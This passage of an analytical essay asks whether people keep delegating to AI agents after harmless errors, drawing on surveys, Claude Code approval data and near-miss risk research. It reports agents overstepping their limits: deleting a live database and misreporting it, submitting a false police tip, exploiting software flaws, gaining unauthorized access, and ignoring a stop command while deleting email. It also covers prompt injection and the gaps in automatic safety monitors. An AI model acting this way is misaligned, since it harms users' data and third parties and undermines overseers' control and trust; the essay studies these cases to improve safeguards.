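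That would be reasonable if the remedies work, but an instruction is a weak remedy. Ignored instructions were the second most common complaint in the Reddit posts the same researchers studied. If the owner of the invented shop writes "never touch the live database" after the deletion, the agent may still touch it, whereas removing its access would prevent that. The people who had never had the failure were more inclined towards the stronger remedy, perhaps because they did not have to live with the inconvenience.

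Part of the gap may also arise because Mittal and colleagues recruited current users, which left out anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. People who would give up after such a failure, but hadn't yet had one, could still take part and lower the other group's average. Suppose, for illustration, that people who carry on after a failure rate their willingness at 4 and people who quit would have rated it at 1. Leaving out the quitters would then produce the whole gap of 0.87 if 29 percent of people had quit. That seems high for everyday failures, so missing quitters probably explain only some of the gap.

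Near-miss bias could still explain part of the gap. As a first test, researchers could sort the 187 written accounts of recent failures by what prevented the damage, then check whether people saved by luck were as willing to delegate again as people saved by a safeguard.

Many harmless errors may have no effect on delegation because people forget them. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 survey participants about a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery and apology unprompted, although 81 percent of the participants who later rated that failure recognized it from experience.

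### Errors as an accepted cost

People may also keep using AI after an error because they think it is worth the trouble. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, long interviews and visits to homes and offices. "Agency" here means a person's ability to shape the world through their own actions.

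Participants who felt that AI had increased their agency did not noticeably change how they used it after errors, even errors that had consequences. An American business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was angry, but said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". She felt that AI had helped her in much larger matters, including leaving a religious cult.

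Rhonda's presentation was close to a near-miss, and only her last-minute work saved the meeting. But she saw it as a failure, not a success, and weighed it against what she gained elsewhere. Someone who reasons this way, like the shop owner who weighs expected losses against time saved, can keep delegating after an error without being biased.

A medical student the researchers call Sal got investment advice containing an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A user who already expects many mistakes learns little from one more, just as one more error hardly changed the estimate of the shop owner who had already recorded 100. Sal's distrust protects him only if he checks the answers, which he was slow to do here.

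The study is better evidence against strong algorithm aversion than for near-miss bias, because people mostly continued as before. Beacock and colleagues also chose people who used chatbots daily, which again excluded people who had stopped using them. Chatbot users can usually read an answer before acting on it, but an agent may send an email before its user can check it.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

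Usage records show what people do without relying on their memory. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. New users used this setting in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, according to Blockchain News, and users who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent.

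Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work in response to a message. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in only when they need to.

On this view, users change how they supervise rather than becoming careless. This is plausible, but a rise in interruptions doesn't prove that users are watching more closely. Interruptions could also become more common because more people use automatic approval. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent.

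The overall interruption rate can rise because more sessions use automatic approval, even if nobody becomes more watchful in either mode. Suppose people interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each action and 21 percent under automatic approval, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If automatic approval then grows from 20 to 40 percent of sessions, the overall rate rises from 5 to 9 percent. The assumed difference between 1 and 21 percent is large, so this shift is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Experienced users may also be setting harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often.

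The rise in automatic approval is just as ambiguous. In the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes it as "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their preferences. Better models do not seem to fully explain why agents work unsupervised for longer. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and jc-aiwiki notes that the growth was smooth across new model releases.

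The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. MarketNews' *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes approval data only for users who signed up after September 19, 2025, according to a figure caption. The study was public by February 20, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day or more. Users who deleted the program after a bad experience never reached that point, so the average could rise with experience even if no individual became more trusting.

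Most importantly, these figures do not link what users allow to the errors they have seen. Users might switch on automatic approval after a long run of work without errors, after an error they managed to undo, or after neither. A useful study would follow the same users over time and check whether they widen an agent's permissions sooner after undoing its mistake than after an error-free session. Anthropic's logs might make that possible, since reverting a file leaves a record.

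### Tired of clicking

People may also stop checking because checking is tedious. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. The company blamed approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

By August, users were approving 97 percent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. They also rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, so they can be critical when a question seems worth their attention.

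Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals on coding work. At some point in each session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the participant approved it. Only 143 participants, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Participants refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

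If tedium alone can make people this inattentive, it could explain rising automatic approval without near-miss bias. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. Anthropic also used these results to promote its own product, auto mode, in which a separate automatic check reviews each action and blocks those that seem risky. That check stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

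On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Since then, a user who approves nothing by hand may only have kept the default. The change also makes harmless errors harder to see. When auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue without asking, so the user may never learn how close it came to doing damage.

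Anthropic described three such errors from its own offices, all stopped by the automatic check. In one, the agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. In another, it tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and the queued deletions would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone had asked for permission to read billing data, and the agent tried to get full administrative control.

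Here a company uses harmless errors to argue for more delegation. The argument is sound to the extent that the check caused the good outcome and will run again next time. But three successes can't show how often the check fails, because a list of prevented incidents leaves out the ones the check missed. The 89 percent result is much better evidence, and it also means the check let through about one dangerous command in nine.

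### A database, a police form and an inbox

Public incidents show how people react to errors too alarming to forget. After Jason Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent had deleted, he said the lesson was to challenge what the agent says. He did not conclude from the recovery that deletions are harmless, as someone who saw it as strong evidence of resilience would have. But challenging an agent's reports only helps catch false ones, and an agent with the same access could delete the database again.

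Anthropic responded to a set of mostly harmless errors by taking access away. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted in unintended ways on real websites and servers. The models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

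In one case, on July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police tip form about an unsolved murder and claimed that it might have seen someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

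Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip did no known damage because the website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter was an ordinary safeguard for the police, but the outcome was closer to luck for Anthropic, which had neither built the filter nor planned to rely on it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

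Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The company also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. The training is meant to lower the chance of an error, while better monitoring should lower the chance that an error does lasting damage. A company that saw these incidents as signs of vulnerability would be expected to respond this way.

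By July 30, though, Anthropic had already reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as it recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside company's test setup let them reach the internet. Axios reported the response in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). When the October cases came to light, Anthropic therefore had more serious events to compare them with. Past accidents helped airlines recognize near-misses in much the same way.

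The October cases also involved government websites, and Anthropic had to brief the White House and notify each agency. A company in that position may cut off access to reassure other people, whatever it thinks of the risk. The restriction also did not apply to its customers' agents. On October 22, less than two weeks after the report, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The two decisions are compatible if the automatic check works well, but they make it hard to tell whether harmless errors had made the company more cautious overall.

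Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had spent weeks using OpenClaw, the agent that the Virginia Tech students tried, on a test inbox, where it behaved well. On February 23, 2026, she connected it to her real email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent seems to have lost that instruction when it condensed the much larger inbox to fit its working memory. It began deleting mail and kept going after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

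Yue called it a "rookie mistake", blaming her own judgment more than the agent. Her case also shows that people can delegate too much without a near-miss. Weeks of work without errors gave her some reason to trust the agent with a small inbox, but much less reason to trust it with a large one. Her only safeguard was an instruction, the remedy that experienced users in the survey mentioned most often.

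PocketOS suffered a clearer loss in its 30-hour outage. Its hosting company added new safeguards after that error, and Anthropic added them after mostly harmless ones. Lemkin and Yue were individual users, and their public comments were about how they should have handled the agent. Four incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but organizations have more means than a single user to add safeguards after an alarming error.

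### Rehberger's warning

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thinks the wider trend is towards carelessness. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, he applies Vaughan's idea to growing over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. He warns that the AI industry could repeat the cultural failures behind the Challenger disaster.

His argument starts from these models being unreliable. They can make mistakes, and attackers can hijack them through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or other text that the model reads. A careful organization would therefore isolate agents from important systems, give them few permissions and have people oversee them. According to the summary in daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, organizations bypass these controls and mistake the absence of successful attacks for strong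 security. Each month without a successful attack then makes the missing controls seem less necessary.

The programmer Simon Willison shares the concern in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), where he asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection while there are no headline-grabbing cases of it causing real economic harm.

There is good evidence that people are dropping controls. According to Anthropic's August figures, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission requests. In March the company had called running the agent without permission requests unsafe in most situations. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed at least some commands without a request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

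It is less clear whether people dropped the controls because nothing bad had happened, which would resemble near-miss bias. They may instead have found approvals tedious or reasonably judged most commands to be safe. Approving every command by hand may also never have been very safe. If people catch only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, replacing their approval with a check that catches 89 percent is an improvement, even if it looks like relaxing the rules.

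Like NASA when it lowered its classification of the O-ring risk, Anthropic changed an official standard after people had got used to departing from it. But Anthropic tested the automatic check before making it the default, whereas NASA put off testing its rings in the cold. The agent and the check could still fail together, for example if both misunderstand the user's request, and a test using dangerous commands written in advance might not reveal that.

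Rehberger's argument is strongest for deliberate attacks. An agent makes mistakes at some rate regardless of anyone's intent, so a long record without harm is at least some evidence of safety, but a period without attacks may show only that attackers had other targets. Anthropic addressed this by having an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, attack its agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which is far better evidence than the absence of known attacks.

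Those attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. Repetitions of one attack are likely to fail for the same reason, so if we count each scenario only once, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. The firm had also developed the attacks against an older model, but a real attacker could keep adjusting them until one worked on the current version.

Anthropic and PocketOS's hosting company both tightened their controls after an error, but this is weak evidence against Rehberger because companies tend to publish the errors they acted on. If a team undoes an agent's mistake and gives the agent the same access the next morning, there is usually no announcement. Disaster inquiries have the opposite bias, since they mostly record warnings that people ignored, so neither they nor company reports can show which response is more common.

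## Wording that makes a harmless error read as a warning

The owner of the invented shop may never see the deletion happen and will usually learn about it from a message that the agent, a colleague or the hosting company writes afterwards. The writer can describe the same event as a quick recovery or a narrow escape. Experiments on other hazards suggest that this choice of wording affects how much risk people take next.

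### Three hazards, two versions

Tinsley and colleagues studied two ways people interpret a near-miss in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier choices, such as taking no precautions. When people saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reversed and they took more precautions. The pattern held in all three settings and among people with different amounts of real experience with the hazard.

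Resilient and vulnerable versions of a near miss differ in content as well as tone. According to Dillon, vulnerable near-miss information highlights how an event almost caused harm, which "adds information" that works against the reassurance. In an invented example, a resilient version might be that a storm passed and left the house undamaged, and a vulnerable version might add that a large tree fell a few feet from the bedroom. Someone who knows about the tree has more evidence of danger, so they would probably worry more.

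These experiments therefore give much stronger support for telling people a fact about the harm that nearly happened than for describing the same facts in a gloomier way.

A later hurricane experiment also included people who had no information about earlier storms. People who knew of a near-miss without any bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than this group, and also less likely than people who knew of a near-miss with a conspicuous bad consequence.

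This may not carry over to agents, because even a gently worded message about a deletion still describes a mistake by the agent. Oil drilling is the closest of the three settings to agent use, because people build the system, run it and decide when to stop.

### Why a hint of harm changes behavior

Dillon believes that what people remember of a near-miss changes their sense of the danger or the consequences, but not their estimate of the likelihood. If so, a shop owner thinking about another error would picture either spending ten dull minutes restoring a backup or losing the customer list, depending on how they heard about the last one.

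That shift can be entirely reasonable. In the earlier calculation, a harm cost the shop $3,000 and the starting risk was 0.50 percent, so the expected loss was $15 per task. Suppose the owner had guessed $3,000 without thinking about what was in the live database, then read a message about the deletion that mentioned every customer and every unfilled order. The owner might now put the loss at $30,000, which raises the expected loss to $150 per task. That is a far bigger change than any that came from revising the chance of an error. But if the owner already knew what the database held, the message only makes the loss more vivid.

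The later hurricane experiment points to optimism as another link. People's willingness to take risks was about the same whatever they had read, but those who had read about an escape without obvious damage felt more optimistic in general, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. However, the researchers did not assign optimism at random, so something else could have raised optimism and lowered caution together. The result also does not quite fit Dillon's account, since an optimistic person presumably expects fewer bad events as well as milder ones.

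### What stopped it, and who is reading

The most useful fact about a harmless agent error is what prevented the damage. Cui, Rosoff and John (2018) varied this fact for a nuclear accident in *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions*. They gave 773 people a story about a plant that began to lose its coolant. A fail-safe design, an individual expert or a coincidence halted the accident, depending on the version. The story also varied in what started the trouble (a software failure, a cyberterrorist attack or an earthquake) and in whether a future radiation leak remained possible.

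In their summary of the results, Cui and colleagues report effects of the accident's cause and of the remaining uncertainty, but they do not report an effect of what halted the accident. About 258 people read each version of how it was halted, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. If people do respond the same way to a fail-safe design as to a coincidence, a message about a harmless error will need to say what stopped the error and explain why that matters.

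They do report that people felt worse, saw more risk and were more inclined to stay away when the cause was external, such as an earthquake, than when it was internal, such as a software failure. An agent's mistake is an internal failure, so readers may find it less alarming than an attack, even though the same mistake can recur without an attacker. People were also more worried when the future impact was uncertain. A message that includes "we don't yet know why the agent chose the live database" will probably, and justifiably, alarm readers more than one that doesn't mention the cause.

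There is other evidence that people pay little attention to luck. *Individuals’ Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time* describes a project Dillon led for CREATE, a University of Southern California center that studies terrorism risk. Participants largely discounted a near-miss attack and how easily it could have killed people if luck had gone the other way. In a test of messages, people who read a "risk inoculation" message along with news of an attack were less likely to postpone going to a public event than people who read only the news. The researchers think the message prompted more analytical thought, so a message that encourages analysis will not always encourage caution.

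Readers also differ in how inclined they are to see near-misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* introduces a questionnaire that measures this tendency. Its developers wrote 21 items, tested them on 298 people recruited online, and kept ten. The scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. The developers also compared the scores with measures of risk-taking and of how much control people feel they have over events, to check that the questionnaire measured something distinct.

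The result makes it harder to find the right wording, because a message that prompts one user to set up a backup may only confirm another's view that the shop can handle anything. It could also explain some of the differences between users in surveys. Two people who delegate differently after the same kind of error may already have differed in how they tend to interpret such errors. Researchers could easily check this by giving the ten questions to agent users before they see an error.

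### What managers stress

Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tested whether small reminders of what managers care about could change how people judge a close call. In three studies, MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near-misses more critically when they encountered subtle cues about accountability, the significance of the project or avoiding risk. Earlier participants had rated a project manager who avoided failure by luck much like one who succeeded.

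As noted earlier, stressing accountability may lead people who expect blame to keep quiet about their own close calls. Stressing the significance of the work avoids that problem because it raises the stakes without singling anyone out.

A study of NASA's unmanned missions, with Dillon as lead author, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) says the study covered in-flight anomalies from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognize near-misses, instead of passing them off as successes, when its leaders emphasized safety over other goals and when they emphasized the significance of projects. Peter Madsen, a coauthor, said that leaders have to back up such talk because employees are good at noticing what their managers really value.

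It is encouraging that the experiments and the records agree, but the records cannot establish the cause. The period includes the loss of Columbia, which could have both led leaders to talk more about safety and made engineers more alert to anomalies. More reports may also mean that people started to record trivial problems. Recording those would still help a team estimate how often its agent goes wrong, if it kept recording them at the same rate.

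Neither kind of evidence covers what happens when colleagues hear different versions of one event. Dillon raises the open question of which interpretation prevails when some people in a group have had resilient near-misses, others have had vulnerable ones, and they discuss them. This could easily happen with an agent, since the engineer who found the copy on the laptop knows how close the shop came to losing its data, while the manager who decides on the agent's permissions may have heard only that the data is back.

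### Warnings about AI mistakes

The most detailed evidence on warnings about AI comes from Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They ran three experiments in which people pretended to be clinicians and looked for an invented disease in tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. People working alone rarely made a mistake.

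Vicente and Matute tested how often people would copy an AI's mistake and whether they would keep making it afterwards. In the first phase, an AI labeled 60 samples as positive or negative. It mislabeled ten, all with a 60–40 split between the colors. In the second phase, people classified 25 more samples without the AI.

The messages came at the beginning. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group learned that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another learned that 80 percent were correct, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and some groups also read a general warning that such systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

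| Experiment | What people read | Errors in phase 1 | Errors in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, AI off throughout | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasize an AI's errors more than its accuracy. The order of the three groups in the first experiment fits that advice, but the evidence is weak. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group given no figure only in the second half of phase 1, and the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from it at all. Comparing the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups tests the wording itself, since both got the same figure, and the difference between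 them was nowhere near significant. Based on the phase 1 averages, the true advantage of "20% wrong" could plausibly be anything from about minus 5 to plus 19 percentage points.

Earlier evidence on the effect of wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute mention two studies in which any figure about an AI's performance, whether an error rate or an accuracy rate, lowered trust. They also mention a study in which the wording did affect how people used an automated aid.

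The general warning did better in the second experiment, where it cut errors by almost half. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group, and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned people made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI. After the AI was turned off, warned people made fewer errors than unwarned people in both experiments. Vicente and Matute's evidence for this benefit in the third experiment is indirect. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI's help, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. When the two experiments are combined, the warning lowered errors by about 12 points after the AI was turned off, which is unlikely to be chance. It lowered errors by about 9 points while the AI was on, but the results were much less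 consistent between the experiments.

The people who received no accuracy figure in the first experiment later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22 percent of the time. The true rate was 17 percent, and no other group's estimate was closer. They had noticed the AI's mistakes but still copied them more than any other group did. As with the Mars rover, people could make a reasonable estimate and still act as if it did not apply to the case in front of them.

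*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a similar example, a study in which a message about the weaknesses of AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but did not reduce how much particular false content influenced their reasoning. So the shop owner might sincerely agree that agents make mistakes and still accept an agent's report that nothing was lost.

Both studies are about advice, and no participant had to decide what the AI could do next. In the tissue experiments, people could compare each label with the sample, whereas an owner who reads that the data has been restored may have nothing to compare the report with.

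### One deletion, two notices

Suppose the shop's data came back only because a developer had copied it to a laptop. A colleague could tell the owner in a single line:

> The agent deleted the wrong database. Reverted, no data lost.

Or the colleague could write a longer notice:

> The agent deleted the live database, which held every customer and order. We restored it from a copy that a developer happened to have made on a laptop that afternoon. The shop has no backup. Without that copy we would have lost everything.

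Both notices are true, but the longer one states what stopped the damage, whether anyone had designed it to do so, and what the shop would otherwise have lost. No experiment appears to have tested such a pair of notices on agent users, so how they would react is a guess. The illustrative numbers from earlier, in which each task saves $20 and a harm costs $3,000, make it easier to work out how they should react.

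An owner who reads the short notice and counts the task as a clean success would estimate the expected loss at about $12.50 per task and keep delegating. A more careful owner would notice that "reverted" could mean the shop had a backup or just got lucky. If the owner gives each an even chance, the expected loss is almost $21, and delegating roughly breaks even. The longer notice removes the doubt, which puts the expected loss at $25, so the owner should stop delegating this job until the shop has a backup.

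People may copy the longer notice's tone when it doesn't fit. If a tested hourly backup had restored the data, a notice that dwelt on losing every customer would be accurate but misleading. The owner's expected loss in that case is about $17, so an owner frightened by the notice would give up work that is still worth delegating. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust an AI model after an explicit warning about bias, even though the model was fair. Such a warning can outweigh what people see of the model's performance.

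The remedy is to give the same facts in both cases and let them differ:

> The agent deleted the live database, which held every customer and order. We restored it from the hourly backup, which we last tested on Monday. No orders had come in since the last backup. The backup does not cover email.

This notice should reassure the owner about deletions without suggesting that the agent can safely send mailings. It also states that luck played a small part, since an hourly backup can lose up to an hour of orders. Most recoveries involve both planning and luck, so describing one only as a "safeguard" or only as "luck" would be incomplete.

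An agent's report can be wrong, so the backup system's records are a better source for what saved the data. The company that sells the agent is a poor judge of which notice to send, because the short notice is better for its business.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest related changes to how agents present their work, based on their study of students. They recommend that agents show the side effects of a task and the limits of what they may do, that users set the agent's freedom separately for each kind of task, and that advice be kept separate from action. A display of side effects would show the owner that a deletion had touched the live database but not why the data survived, so the notice would still need to include that explanation.

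A test would need only three groups, because the short notice is the same whatever saved the data. One group would read the short notice, one the laptop notice and one the backup notice, and everyone would then set the agent's permissions. Comparing the two longer notices would be most informative, since they are similar in length and equally frank about the stakes. If people give the agent equally broad permissions after reading either one, they are ignoring what stopped the damage. The test would need about 525 people at the group size suggested earlier for a direct test.

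### Warnings that wear off

Even a well-written notice may work only for a short time. CREATE's *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, which describes another project that Dillon led, says that seeing a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened encourages precautions "at least initially".

In a field study and two laboratory experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014, *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*) found that as time passed after a failed attack, people saw less risk of similar attacks and came to think the failed attack had been further from succeeding. This change in how they saw the failed attack partly explained why they saw less risk. Their sense of the risk from terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts raised it again.

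For the shop, this would mean that the owner's specific worry about deletions fades first and a vague unease about agents lasts longer. The owner needs nearly the opposite. Some fading is justified, because months of good work are evidence about the agent. But a shop without a backup in April is just as exposed in October if nobody has set one up. A notice therefore helps most if it leads the owner to change something that day, such as removing the agent's access to the live database, because the change will remain in place after the worry fades.

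Dillon and colleagues also found that people struggle to judge how close a near-miss was without something to compare it with, and that people who know of different earlier attempts can judge the same event differently. An owner reading about a first deletion has nothing to compare it with, so the sentence about what the shop would have lost provides a rough comparison.

People may also stop noticing a warning that is repeated. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a paper about disclaimers on AI answers, raises this possibility for standard text shown under every answer, which it compares to banner advertisements. The coding test that Anthropic commissioned provides some support, since participants refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Vicente and Matute showed their warning only once, before a task that took about 13 minutes, so their results can't show how repetition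 would change its effect.

An agent that makes several small mistakes a day would soon produce a hundred notices. A team could reserve the full notice for errors that were stopped only by luck or could have done serious harm, and put the rest in a log with a weekly count, which is the owner's best evidence of how often the agent goes wrong. Sorting the errors is the hard part, because someone must first find out what stopped each one.
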